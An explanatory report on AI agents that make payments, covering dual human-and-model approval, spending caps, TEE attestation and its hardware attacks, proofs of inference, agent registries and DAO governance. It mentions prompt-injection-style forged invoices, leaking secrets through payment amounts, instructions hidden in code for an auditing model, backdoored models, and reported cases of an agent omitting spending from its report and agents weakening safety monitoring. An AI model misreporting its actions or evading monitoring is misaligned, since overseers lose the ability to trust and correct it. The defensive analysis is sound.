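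### Two approvals for a risky payment

In *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026*, Buterin proposes that risky actions require approval from both the human and the model, and that the human can overrule the model only after a delay or some extra effort. He reasons that people get distracted and don't study the latest scams, while models make mistakes and attackers can design text specifically to fool them. He hopes the two will fail on different occasions. He thinks it is reasonable to let the agent spend up to $100 a day without asking.

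Suppose the human misses 10 per cent of bad requests and the model misses 5 per cent. If their errors are independent, both miss 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5 per cent of bad requests, or one in 200. But if the human misses every bad request that the model misses, both miss 5 per cent, or one in 20, which is ten times as many and no better than using the model alone.

The agent and the owner are more likely to make the same error when they rely on the same information. A forged invoice with the right logo and a plausible story could fool both. If the owner reads only the agent's summary of the invoice, the owner sees the agent's mistake instead of the document. If the owner phones the supplier on a number from last year's contract, their errors should be much closer to independent, because the owner is using information that the attacker didn't write.

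Replacing the human with a second model would probably make the overlap worse, since Allen and colleagues note that different models tend to fail in similar ways. In a small example from *Proof-Gated Signing*, a Claude model acting as reviewer approved all five deposits it saw to a fake bridge, the same trick that had fooled the Claude models operating the wallet. Giving the reviewer a simulation of each transaction helped with some attacks but made it do worse on one, in which the attacker was about to tamper with an exchange. The reviewer approved two out of five trades on that exchange without a simulation, and all five after seeing a clean one.

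### Approval by habit

The assumption that a human misses only 10 per cent of bad requests is very optimistic. Programmers approve 97 per cent of the permission prompts from Anthropic's coding agent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of these prompts are harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove much. In Anthropic's tests, however, people blocked only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 per cent, as the website Hyrax reports. The rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

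These figures make the case for two approvals look much weaker. The human misses 86 per cent and the classifier 11 per cent, so even if their errors are independent, both miss 9.5 per cent, only 1.5 percentage points less than the classifier alone. The comparison may understate how well people would review payments, because Anthropic built the classifier and used the comparison to justify making it the default, and because a line of code is harder to judge than a $4,000 payment to a stranger. Still, the human error rate would have to fall a long way to reach 10 per cent.

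*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) also found that people approve too much. Participants who relied on approval prompts accepted 40 per cent of the prompted actions that went beyond the agent's task. In the study's initial sample, participants who wrote their own policies in advance blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those who relied on prompts, though only 16 people were in the policy group. Poorly written rules are a problem for wallets too, because a contract will enforce a careless rule as strictly as a careful one. However, a daily cap is easier to write than a general policy on what an agent may do.

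The number of prompts is a major reason human confirmation fails. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and human review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 cases the prompt didn't make clear what the action would do.

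*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that prompts should show whether an action can be undone, and that irreversible actions should need stronger confirmation. This would work well for files. But nearly every blockchain payment is irreversible, so the owner would get the strong warning every time and soon learn to ignore it. For payments, the amount is a better test of when to require stronger confirmation.

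Buterin's $100 allowance may therefore protect the owner as well as save time. If the agent can buy ink without asking, it interrupts the owner only for the paper bill and a few other large payments each month, and the owner might read those requests. A hardware wallet that requires a button press for every transaction is stricter in principle, but its owner could easily get used to pressing without looking.

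### What a spending cap doesn't cover

A wallet's rules apply only to transactions from that wallet. An agent that can spend only $100 a day can still email the shop's customer list to a stranger, delete the shop's accounts, or write the owner a convincing note about why a large payment is urgent. These actions could cost the shop far more than $100.

Payments can also leak private data, so Buterin recommends limiting the number of transactions, their amounts and any extra data attached to them. The amounts alone can leak a secret. USDC divides each dollar into a million parts, so a payment of less than a dollar can carry six digits. Three such payments can carry a 16-digit card number, for under $3. A list of approved recipients doesn't prevent this, because the blockchain is public and the attacker can read the amounts even when the money goes to the shop's usual paper supplier.

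Running several agents can multiply the amount a thief can take each day. If the owner gives ten agents $100 a day each, a thief who controls them all can empty a $10,000 wallet in 10 days instead of 100. The same email could well trick all the agents that run on the same model and read the same mailbox. *SoK* notes more generally that wallets usually check payments one at a time, so a series of valid payments can add up to more than the owner intended, and colluding agents can split the spending while each stays within its own limit. An overall cap on the shared account would fix this for one owner's agents, but the permissions described in Base's documentation give each spender a separate allowance.

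### What banks and card issuers already offer

A bank's daily limit is also enforced outside the model. The stablecoin company Eco lists card controls for agents as well as blockchain ones, including single-use virtual cards and special Mastercard tokens. Even Ledger's device can confirm a card payment through Mastercard. Ordinary software can also enforce a limit. *Agent Contracts* (2026) describes a layer around the model that counts an agent's actions and stops the agent at a maximum. This layer needs no blockchain and works even if the model doesn't follow instructions. An attacker who can run commands on a personal computer might be able to edit that software, but the bank's limit is on the bank's computers. Any of these limits can apply to both hosted and local agents.

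A bank can also sometimes recover the stolen money, and it may notice the theft sooner because it sees many customers' payments and can call the owner about an unusual payment. The owner of a blockchain wallet has to arrange the monitoring.

A blockchain lets owners write whatever spending rule they like, such as an hourly cap for one supplier that expires in March, without waiting for a bank to offer it. Nobody at a bank can waive the rule by mistake, and outsiders can read the contract to confirm that the limit exists. Attackers can read it too, and learn exactly how much they can request without exceeding the limit. These features are very useful to several businesses that share an account and don't trust one another, but much less useful to one owner with a decent bank. A blockchain can also cancel a whole transaction if a condition fails, which is hard to reproduce when the payment and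 the purchase go through separate companies.

Very small payments are probably the strongest case for using a blockchain. *SoK* argues that card networks are poorly suited to such payments because they must authorise each one separately. But Allen and colleagues conclude that the cryptocurrency industry has not yet shown with numbers that its systems serve agents better than centralised ones.

Gong argues that this infrastructure is valuable because it lets people safely delegate more kinds of actions, not because it makes agents as autonomous as possible. By that standard, the print shop gains very little. Its agent pays a dozen known suppliers a month, and a bank account with a daily limit and a list of approved payees would do the same job and offer some chance of recovering a mistaken payment. The infrastructure better suits an agent that makes a thousand data purchases a day from strangers,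 at a tenth of a cent each. Payments that small aren't worth disputing, and a cap of $2 a day would cover them.

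## Proving what code an agent ran

An agent that buys data from strangers a thousand times a day knows very little about the sellers. Suppose the print shop's agent pays an outside agent for credit checks on new customers. The seller advertises a leading model but could run a much cheaper one and keep the difference. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) notes that someone who sends a prompt to a hosted model gets back only text. The customer can't tell from the text which model wrote it, whether the operator compressed the model to save money, or whether the operator cut the answer short. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) adds that customers can't check for hidden instructions or confirm that the model did as much reasoning as the provider advertised.

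Customers of big companies also have trouble verifying what code an agent ran. According to Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), a routing service could secretly substitute another model to cut costs, or an attacker could alter the text on its way to the user. A log of the agent's actions isn't enough proof, because the seller provides it and the buyer can't tell whether anything is missing.

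The buyer could get better evidence in three ways. The seller's hardware can sign a statement about the program it is running, the seller can supply a mathematical proof of the calculation, or other people can repeat the calculation while the seller's deposit is at stake.

### A signed statement from the processor

A trusted execution environment (TEE), the protected area of a processor, can produce the signed statement, called an attestation. It works roughly like this:

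1. The seller loads the agent's program into the TEE.
2. The processor computes a hash of the program, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character.
3. The processor signs the hash, using a secret that the manufacturer built into the chip. The signed statement can also cover the program's output.
4. The buyer checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the program they expected.

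This kind of proof can cover all of the agent's software, including the part that runs tools, with little loss of speed. Allen and colleagues report that Nvidia's protected mode slows a model with 8 billion parameters by less than 7 per cent and one with 70 billion hardly at all.

In return, the buyer has to trust the chip's manufacturer. A manufacturer working with a spy agency could issue valid attestations for a fake TEE, and outsiders might never notice. The buyer also has to trust that the chip has no serious bugs. Allen and colleagues cite ÆPIC Leak, a flaw that let attackers use software alone to steal secrets from running programs and forge attestations. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) described another software-only attack, which extracts the root secret behind attestation from one generation of AMD's server chips.

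### When the seller owns the machine

TEEs are easier to attack for someone who can open the computer. In 2025 researchers disclosed two attacks of this kind, TEE.fail and Battering RAM. Both use a device that sits between the computer's memory modules and their slots, according to *TEE Anchor* (2026). They exploit the fact that when the same data is written to the same address twice, current TEEs encrypt it the same way both times, which can reveal secrets to an attacker. Researchers used TEE.fail to extract an Intel key that attestation depends on. Someone with that key could in principle produce a false attestation that a program is running in a TEE.

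Chip makers knowingly accepted this weakness. An earlier generation of Intel's TEEs had stronger memory protection, but Allen and colleagues explain that manufacturers gave it up to protect terabytes of memory at low cost. A software update can't restore the stronger protection because the encryption is built into the processor.

An attacker would struggle to attach such a device in a guarded data centre. But a seller who runs the credit-check agent on a server in the back office can open the case at any time, and the seller is the person the attestation is supposed to keep honest. No seller would go to this trouble to cheat on a two-dollar credit check, but one might if the TEE protected a wallet with millions in it.

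One remedy is to add evidence that the chip is in a particular secured data centre, as *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes. The buyer then has to trust whoever guards the building, usually a large cloud company. That is a drawback for agents marketed as free from any company's control.

### Renting a model without showing it your data

TEEs look much better when a cloud company owns the machine and the user wants to keep data private from that company. The agent's software can then stay on the user's computer and call a large model in a remote TEE, which is a middle way between a hosted agent and a local one. Buterin wants this for questions that are too hard for his laptop.

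*Mind the Trust Gap*, by Biderman, Narayan and Ré, describes a prototype built at Stanford that runs a model inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). The user's computer first creates a fresh key and agrees on a shared secret with the TEE. The server then proves that its processor and graphics chip are genuine and running in protected mode, and the user's computer compares the hash of the server's software with a published one. The user's computer sends the encrypted prompt only after these checks. The TEE decrypts the prompt, runs the model and encrypts the answer. Each message carries a number, so nobody can record an old message and send it again.

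The initial check took two to six seconds. After that, with 4 to 16 requests at a time, a model with 3 billion parameters ran about 28.5 per cent slower than without protection, and one with 8 billion ran 4.6 per cent slower. For a model with 32 billion parameters and long prompts, the delay was less than 1 per cent. The protection therefore causes the least delay for large models, which people can't easily run at home.

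Biderman and colleagues designed the system so that users need to trust only their own computer and the chip makers, Nvidia and AMD. But their demonstration ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud with closed-source software, so users had to trust Azure too. Several companies, including Venice and Tinfoil, already sell private inference of this kind.

The print shop's owner could use such a service to have a strong model read invoices without the provider seeing them. The provider could still raise its prices or withdraw the model. As with a model at home, nobody would watch for forged invoices or scams unless the provider also put its filters inside the TEE.

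### A mathematical proof of the answer

A cryptographic proof doesn't require trust in the hardware. The provider first publishes a commitment to the model's parameters, *W*, which works like a hash: it fixes the parameters without revealing them. For a prompt *x* and a random seed *r* (models choose their words partly at random), the model's answer is

*y* = *F*(*W*, *x*, *r*).

The provider sends *y* along with a proof that it is the correct result for the committed parameters. The buyer can check the proof without having the parameters.

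Anyone can check such a calculation without repeating it. Most of a model's computation is multiplying large tables of numbers. To test whether *A* × *B* = *C*, a checker can pick a random list of numbers, *v*, and compare *A* × (*B* × *v*) with *C* × *v*. Multiplying a table by a list takes far less work than multiplying two large tables, and if *C* is wrong, the two results will almost never match. Proof systems for language models extend this kind of random test to the whole calculation.

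Most of the computation goes into producing the proof. An earlier system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with 7 billion parameters. In August 2026, Allen and colleagues still described the computation as prohibitive and several orders of magnitude away from practical for the largest language models. Their example used a network with about 18 million parameters.

In November, Anthropic released FlashProve, which has proved that answers came from Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400.7 billion parameters that uses about 16 billion of them for each token. *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) calls this "intermediate progress". Solberg, who works at MoonMath.ai, published Sable the same month. The slowdown for FlashProve below comes from *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec,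 2026). The other figures come from Solberg, who has an interest in the comparison.

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model proved | 400.7 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
| Time, compared with running the model | 70 to 95 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| What a proof covers | One token by default | The whole reply, including random choices and where it stops |
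| Size of proof | About 18.8 MB | 106 to 477 MiB |
| Hides the model's parameters | Yes | No |

Solberg recommends Sable for open-weight models because its proofs reveal a little about the model's parameters. A closed model's parameters would leak after about 20,000 proofs.

Proving a request of 4,096 tokens with Sable costs 6.4 cents at public prices for rented hardware. That is trivial for an agent about to pay an $1,800 paper bill. But an agent that makes a thousand purchases a day at a tenth of a cent each would spend $64 a day on proofs to protect $1 of purchases, if each purchase needed a proof of that size.

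Both systems also require the seller to convert the model to whole-number arithmetic, because a proof needs exactly one correct answer and ordinary models round their numbers slightly differently on different hardware. Sable's version of one model picks the same next token as the original 86.3 per cent of the time. Its versions of two newer models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on two standard tests, so the loss of quality may be small. Song's system is meant to prove answers from models as companies normally run them, but one of its main demonstrations took 450 seconds for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters.

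These proofs cover only the model's calculation. They don't show whether the rest of the agent's software gave the model the real invoice or carried out the payment the model requested.

Another method takes less computation because it checks only a random sample of the calculation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the seller needed 5.8 milliseconds to commit to a record of the whole calculation. The buyer then picks a random path through the model and checks the numbers along it. This should catch a seller who runs a cheaper model, but Allen and colleagues warn that it isn't yet secure against one who fabricates the entire record.

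### Repeating the calculation with money at stake

The seller can also leave a deposit and let others repeat the work. The seller posts the result on a blockchain, where it becomes final after a waiting period unless someone disputes it. The smart contract can't run the whole model to settle a dispute, so both sides submit their state at the halfway point of the calculation. If the states match, the disagreement is in the second half; otherwise, it is in the first. The halving repeats until one step remains, which takes about 20 rounds for a calculation of a million steps. The contract runs that step itself, and whoever got it wrong loses their deposit.

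When nobody objects, the direct cost is a delay and whatever the checkers spend on repeating the work. Buyers don't need to trust any particular checker, but at least one honest checker has to be paying attention. The deposit also has to be large enough. If cheating gains the seller *g*, the chance of getting caught is *p* and the deposit is *D*, cheating pays whenever

(1 − *p*) × *g* > *p* × *D*.

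If a seller could gain $100 by cheating and had a 10 per cent chance of getting caught, the deposit would have to be at least $900. If sellers are nearly always honest, checkers rarely find anything, so some may stop looking unless somebody pays them. The chance of getting caught then falls, and the deposit has to rise.

Blockchain systems such as Arbitrum already use this method for simpler calculations. According to Allen and colleagues, it has not yet been practical for AI models, partly because keeping a verifiable record of every change to memory is too slow. Honest checkers with different hardware can also get slightly different results, which looks like cheating. A project called Verde fixes the order of the arithmetic so that every machine gets the same answer, while another, TAO, accepts differences within a set tolerance.

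Checkers also need to see the input to repeat the work. For a credit check, this would mean giving a customer's financial details to strangers.

### A public register of agents

ERC-8004, the proposed Ethereum standard for listing agents, would let the print shop's agent look up a seller before paying. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard's three registries. The Identity Registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file listing its services and contact details. The Reputation Registry holds scores left by clients. The Validation Registry holds independent checkers' records of whether an agent's work passed, based on an attestation, a cryptographic proof or a rerun of the work.

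Only the Validation Registry, therefore, could hold real evidence about what an agent ran. It had no confirmed deployment on the main networks when the study's data ended on 13 May 2026. The other two registries opened in late January and early February and gained entries quickly.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a working address | 3% | 4% | 15% |
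| Reviewers flagged as coordinated fakes | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no reviews left after removing those | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of posting a review | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Most entries are placeholders. On Ethereum, 1 per cent of the wallets own 58.5 per cent of the registered agents. Gong cites a second study that also found many registrations and little use.

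The reputation scores mislead buyers who take them at face value. The registry doesn't let owners rate their own agents, but they can do it from another account. At the median price, a thousand fake reviews on Base would cost $2.70. A seller may not need that many. *AgentValve* (2026), a proposal for controlling payments between agents, reports that a single top score lifts the median rated agent above 90, a threshold a buyer might use for trust. More than 98 per cent of reviews include neither a declared proof of payment nor a link to a task. Requiring proof of payment would help somewhat, though a seller could pay itself from a second account and lose only the fees.

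### Permanent records and missing ones

The blockchain preserves every fake review, as it was designed to. It can show that nobody has changed a record since it was submitted, but not that the record was true at that moment, as Allen and colleagues point out in their chapter on misconceptions. Their example is a camera that signs its photographs to prove they are authentic. If someone photographs an AI-generated picture on a screen, the camera will still produce a valid signature.

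Likewise, an entry that lists an AI model, a question and the model's supposed answer doesn't prove that the model produced the answer, because the seller could have written the entry by hand.

The operator can publish a hash of the agent's log every hour, and anyone who later receives the log can confirm that nobody has edited it. But the hash will still match if the agent never recorded an action. The operator may also be able to roll back a log kept inside a TEE, as it can the agent's memory. Allen and colleagues describe defences in which several machines, or a public blockchain, keep track of the latest state. They also cite research showing that developers often get the blockchain version wrong.

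An auditor who knows which wallets an agent uses can check its log of payments against the blockchain, which records every transfer whether or not the agent reports it. For example, the spending that OpenAI's agent left out of its report in June was still on the test blockchain. There is no such public record of the emails an agent sends or the files it deletes.

A developer can also publish the hash of an open-weight model on a blockchain, so that the print shop's owner can check that the downloaded copy is authentic.

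### The case for "proof of control"

Advocates want to go further and make agents prove that they have permission before they act. *The AI industry 'hates crypto people'* (Roberts, 2026), an article in Fortune, presents their case through Tricia Wang, who leads the Advanced AI Society. Wang argues that people can't supervise agents that make trillions of transactions, so machines will have to do the monitoring. At present the public relies on companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic to contain their own agents, which Wang sums up as "trust me, bro". The alternative is to rely on an outside evaluator such as METR. Her group proposes a standard called "proof of control", which would require agents to verify that they are authorised to act and prevent them from falsifying their own logs. The tools would include shared ledgers and zero-knowledge proofs.

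Roberts acknowledges that some will call the proposal self-serving because several of the group's members come from the cryptocurrency world. But its advisers also include the cryptographer Bruce Schneier, and the Linux Foundation, a long-standing supporter of open-source software, houses the first version of the standard. Roberts, who edits Fortune's cryptocurrency coverage, doesn't claim to know whether this is the best solution.

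Wang is right that a company's assurances about its own agents are weak evidence, since OpenAI's agents have weakened the company's own safety monitoring. A check outside the agent's reach or a log it can't edit would help in such cases. Neither has to use a blockchain. A company could keep the log on a separate system that the agent can't access, although outsiders would then have to trust the company not to edit the log.

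### Correct execution and good behaviour

Suppose the print shop's agent runs in a flawless TEE, a proof accompanies every answer, and the log is complete. The agent could still pay $4,000 to a thief if the model fails to detect a forged invoice, because the agent has permission to pay invoices. The attestation, proofs and log would all be correct, but they would not prevent the loss.

The main objection to relying on verification for safety is that it shows only that the program ran as written, and the program includes a model that people can fool. If the model's developer hid a backdoor in it, a proof would confirm that the model ran as the developer intended.

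Verification is still useful alongside other evidence. If researchers have tested a model and published its hash, a buyer can confirm that the seller is running that model and not a cheaper one, so the test results apply. After a theft, the shop's owner could rule out a swapped model and look for a forged invoice instead. Anthropic suggests that proofs could also help check whether companies comply with rules on the pace of AI development.

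But many sellers want to keep their agent's code secret. An attestation then gives the buyer the hash of a program they have never seen, which shows only that some particular program is running. A zero-knowledge proof could in principle show that secret code has a certain property, but Allen and colleagues see two difficulties: the proof would apply to a piece of code rather than to the agent the buyer is dealing with, and requirements such as "contains no known vulnerabilities" are hard to express mathematically.

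They describe a possible remedy in which a language model audits the secret program inside a TEE. The model looks for backdoors and unsafe components, then scores the program. The TEE signs the score together with the program's hash, and the code never leaves the TEE. When the seller's agent later presents an attestation with the same hash, the buyer knows that the score applies to the program now running.

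The weakness is the auditor's judgement. Allen and colleagues leave open how reliable such audits are, especially when someone has written the code to hide a backdoor from the auditor. Comments in the code can contain instructions to the auditor. If the auditing model is public, a dishonest seller could also revise the code privately until it passes, and the buyer would then receive a mistaken score with a valid signature.

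Huang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *TRUST*, propose that programs, language models and human experts stake deposits and vote on whether an agent's reasoning is sound, with a blockchain recording their decisions. In their medical example, a model confuses a patient's age with other figures but still arrives at the right risk score. Neither proving that the model ran correctly nor checking its answer would reveal the error. The researchers calculate that honest voters would profit and malicious ones would lose money. In their tests, however, the system was accurate only 72.4 per cent of the time. At that rate, more than a quarter of the verdicts on the blockchain would be wrong.

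## Ownership through tokens and votes

Some developers sell tokens that let holders vote on matters such as how an agent spends its money or which models it uses. Supporters describe this as shared ownership and see it as a check on the companies that control hosted agents, but buyers usually own much less than "shared ownership" suggests.

### What a token buyer gets

Suppose the developer of an invoice agent issues a million tokens and the print shop's owner buys 1,000. The shop owner gets a blockchain entry that other people may want to buy, and perhaps a thousandth of the votes. The developer keeps the server, the model's files and the key to the agent's wallet. If the model is open-weight, the shop owner can download it, but so can people with no tokens.

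Some tokens don't come with a vote. *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2026) compares the tokens of 48 DAOs with classes of company shares, and looks separately at voting rights and rights to money. It leaves out projects such as Graph Protocol, where a small group makes all the decisions. Many people also buy tokens for reasons other than control. Wu (2026) points out in *Where AI meets blockchain* that the same AI token can be a means of payment, a reward for work and an investment.

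The price of an agent's token may have little to do with what the agent owns. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* reports that the tokens of Axelrod, a trading agent, were worth $22.7 million at their peak, while its treasury never held more than $2,244. Sharing out that treasury would have given holders about one cent for every $100 their tokens were worth at the peak.

A few designs come closer to ownership of the agent. Xia and colleagues describe ERC-7857, a proposed Ethereum standard that represents an agent as a unique token and can include the model's encrypted parameters.

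### The argument for user-owned AI

Illia Polosukhin helped invent the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and later co-founded the blockchain company NEAR. In *User-Owned AI is NEAR*, Polosukhin (2024) objects to a world where "a few mega-corporations control the most powerful human resource: intelligence". He wants NEAR to fund an alternative in which people earn money for supplying data and computing power, and can verify how developers trained a model and what it produced.

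Polosukhin doesn't explain what the users would own. The post doesn't describe shares or votes, and the money for the plan belongs to a Swiss foundation that he runs. In a later interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *User-Owned AI*, he emphasizes privacy more, which NEAR provides by running models in protected hardware.

Allen and colleagues give a fuller argument for voting. A company can change its agent's rules overnight without telling anyone. If the rules are in a smart contract, everyone can read them, and the contract can carry out the result of a vote without a trusted authority. The blockchain could also keep a permanent history of the principles that developers trained a model to follow. Different communities could govern their own versions of an open model without having to agree on one set of values. Allen and colleagues add that AI companies have tried unusual corporate structures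 to protect their social aims, but that these gave way under pressure from large investors and suppliers of computing power.

Public rules help only with disputes that their writers foresaw. In 2024 three AI projects, Fetch.ai, SingularityNET and Ocean Protocol, merged their tokens in a $7.5 billion deal. Ocean withdrew in October 2025 amid a dispute over about $84 million in tokens. Wu notes that no established legal framework existed to settle the dispute.

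The claim that no single party can change the rules also depends on how many votes each party has.

### How DAOs count votes

Most DAOs give one vote per token. Suppose ten print shops share a purchasing agent. One large shop holds 6,400 tokens and the other nine hold 400 each, or 3,600 together. The large shop wins every vote, even if all the others oppose it.

Quadratic voting reduces this advantage by giving each account votes equal to the square root of its tokens. The large shop gets √6,400 = 80 votes and the others get √400 = 20 each, or 180 together, so they can now outvote it. But if the large shop can split *T* tokens evenly among *n* accounts, it gets √(*n* × *T*) votes.

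| Method | Large shop's votes | Other nine shops' votes | Large shop's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per token | 6,400 | 3,600 | 64% |
| Quadratic, one account each | 80 | 180 | 31% |
| Quadratic, large shop uses 16 accounts | 320 | 180 | 64% |
| Quadratic, large shop uses 64 accounts | 640 | 180 | 78% |

With 64 accounts, the large shop has a bigger share than it had under the simple rule. Quadratic voting therefore needs a reliable way to check that each account belongs to a different person. Allen and colleagues consider the existing methods imperfect, and these methods also conflict with the privacy that blockchain users expect.

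Most token holders don't have time to study proposals. Delegation lets them assign their votes to someone who does, and usually take them back later. But delegation tends to favour people who already have many votes. *Fairness in Token Delegation* (2025) notes that the voting site Tally lets users sort delegates by voting power, by number of supporters or at random, but does little to help them find one who shares their views.

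### Who votes

*Systematizing DAO Governance* (Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues, 2026) examined 54 DAOs as of October 2026. In the median DAO, votes cast on recent proposals equalled 4.3 per cent of all tokens. The largest delegate held about 42 per cent of the delegated votes, and the ten largest about 98 per cent.

A quorum, the minimum number of votes that makes a decision valid, is supposed to prevent a handful of people from deciding for everyone. In 24 of the 38 DAOs where the researchers could calculate this, the largest delegate could meet the quorum alone, though that delegate might still lose the vote. In another 11 DAOs, the quorum was larger than all the delegated votes combined, so holders would have to delegate more before any proposal could pass.

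These figures have some weaknesses. The turnout figure counts every token in existence, including any that the project holds and never votes with. The sample also leaves out DAOs that vote only off the blockchain. One person may control several accounts, which would make power even more concentrated than it appears.

DAOs with more valuable tokens had more holders and delegates, but Madhwal and colleagues found no reliable sign that their votes were more evenly spread. The comparison included only 28 DAOs, so it could have missed a moderate effect.

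Insiders, as well as large investors, can influence a DAO's decisions. *Slaying the Dragon* (2025) cites a study of 872 DAOs which found that in 7.54 per cent of them, people with a role in the project, such as developers and administrators, had enough votes on average to decide matters alone.

### From a vote to a new model at Botto

Token holders help train Botto, an AI artist that the German artist Mario Klingemann started in 2021, by voting on its images. Each week Botto generates about 70,000 images, and a model of its taste narrows them down. Token holders vote on the remaining images, and the winner goes to auction. The votes also become training data, which influences what Botto makes. Simon Hudson, who leads the DAO, told Meier in *Inside the BottoDAO* that 100 to 200 people usually vote each week, and he called the structure "plutocratic".

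Changes to the system itself take a longer route, which Botto describes in a guide for members.

| Step | Time | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Discussion in a chat group | No limit | Any member |
| Review of the written proposal | Up to 3 days | Moderators; the guide names "choobie" and "hudsonsims" |
| Debate on a forum | 7 days, or longer if moderators extend it | The team, which then locks the text |
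| Choice of a voting date | Within the next week | Moderators and the proposer |
| Vote on the website Snapshot | 3 days | Administrators, who run the vote |
| Change to the art engine | Varies | Whoever maintains the engine |

In July 2024 a member proposed that Botto's "Guardian" be allowed to add new image models without a vote each time, because new models appear unpredictably and the DAO risked missing good ones. *BIP-55* (verox.eth, 2024) required the models to be open-source and the Guardian to publish every change. Each new model would start with 15 per cent of the images put to the weekly vote, and Botto would drop it if its share fell below 5 per cent by the end of a three-month period.

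The holders approved this by 790,250 tokens to none, handing over one of their most important decisions. The vote passed the quorum of 500,000 but used less than 1 per cent of the 93.9 million tokens that Botto's *Token Distribution* lists for that November. The proposal doesn't name the Guardian, but Meier describes Klingemann as the project's guardian, and according to Botto, Klingemann still makes core contributions to the art engine.

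A vote in June 2025 had a similar result. *BIP-79* (MannyBotto, 2025) proposed connecting the art engine to a store of memories and two research agents, and allowing later changes to such agents and tools without waiting for a new three-month period. The proposal passed by 1.3 million tokens to none.

Spending also requires signatures from three of the team members who hold the treasury's six keys, according to Botto's *Treasury*.

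The *Botto DAO governance and tokenomics relational sustainability brief* (INCA DAO Research, 2025) argues that whoever controls the servers can override the DAO, and that the weekly votes are unpaid work to train the AI. The first point seems right, but the second is overstated because voters receive part of the auction proceeds.

### The enforcement gap

If a DAO's treasury is in a smart contract, it can enforce a vote to spend money without anyone at the DAO having to agree to make the payment. The proposal contains the transaction, for example $1,800 to a paper supplier. If enough token holders approve, the contract sends the money, often after a delay that gives people time to spot a mistake.

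A vote alone can't replace the agent's model, because the model is a file on a computer outside the blockchain. Somebody has to log in to that computer and load another file, and if the operator refuses, the smart contract can't do it. The DAO can stop paying the operator, but the old model will keep running for as long as someone else pays for it.

Allen and colleagues suggest that developers could put down a deposit and lose it unless they proved they had trained the model as the DAO decided. Current proof-of-training methods are far from handling the most advanced models. A DAO could more easily require the agent to run in protected hardware that loads only an approved model, although the operator could still turn the machine off.

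Existing projects mostly avoid the problem by not putting the models to a vote. Modulus Labs and Giza, two companies exploring DAOs for AI networks, limit governance to technical settings.

A company that hosts an agent does not have this gap, because it runs the servers and can carry out its own decisions. It can also consult the public without issuing tokens. In the Collective Constitutional AI project, which involved Anthropic, members of the public proposed principles for a model and voted on them. The resulting model showed less social bias than one trained on the standard principles. But the public had no way to force the company to use the results. Allen and colleagues find that AI companies have not meaningfully adopted such methods.

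### What token holders gained and lost

*Paper Agents, Paper Gains* is the most detailed study of how buyers of agent tokens have fared. Two of its three authors work at Pantera Capital, a cryptocurrency investor, and the third is at IC3 and the blockchain company Ava Labs. They started with more than 1,900 crypto projects marketed as AI, found 1,035 that offered trading or investment, and examined ten prominent ones closely.

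Only three of the ten projects actively traded with pooled money. Two made passive investments, and five gave advice or simulated trades. Even when an agent's wallet was public, the researchers couldn't tell whether the software or a person had started a trade. The ElizaOS team told them that "LLMs cannot trade well" without human insight. This is decent evidence that some prominent agents were less autonomous than buyers might have assumed, but it comes from only ten of the 1,900 projects and interviews with two teams.

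The financial results cover a different group, 11 agents on the Solana blockchain and the 925,323 wallets that held their tokens. By the end of February 2026, the holders had lost a net $191.7 million. The study's figures imply that the winners made about $2.2 billion and the losers lost about $2.4 billion. The top 1 per cent of winning wallets (2,590 wallets) took 81.4 per cent of the gains.

About 62 per cent of the wallets lost money, but most of the losses were small. The median wallet in ai16z, the largest project, lost $3.93. Most of the overall loss came from one project, Aiccelerate DAO, which had about 1 per cent of the wallets. Its holders lost an average of $16,614 each, or about $166 million in total.

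That figure may be too high. The researchers had daily balances, not records of individual trades, so they treated every increase in a wallet as a purchase at that day's price. If a founder received free tokens at the peak, the wallet would later show a large loss even though the founder paid nothing. One Aiccelerate wallet accounts for a loss of $56.7 million, and the method can't show whether its owner spent that much.

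The study also covers only one boom and bust. Solana's own currency fell 54 per cent from its peak during the main study period, so agent tokens would probably have fallen even if the agents had done well. The tokens fell much further, by 93 per cent on average.

The agents' treasuries were still up $34.3 million, though most of that gain was unrealized. Token holders didn't automatically benefit, because they owned the tokens and not the treasuries' investments.

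### Whether more owners make an agent safer

Spreading votes among many people could prevent a developer from quietly removing an agent's spending limit, but it also gives each voter little reason to study proposals. If the print shop's owner has a thousandth of the tokens and a careful vote would save the treasury $10,000, the shop's share of the benefit is about $10, which is little compensation for an evening spent reading the proposal. *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) found that the most common kind of agent token is dormant, and probably few people study proposals for those.

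The low turnout supports the worry that nobody will use the power to correct an agent, but votes are concentrated enough that a few large holders often could. The danger is that these holders have bought influence without a duty to supervise, and outsiders may not know who they are.

Voting is also slow. Botto's process takes roughly 10 to 20 days from review to result. In that time, a thief could take $1,000 to $2,000 from an agent with a $100 daily limit.

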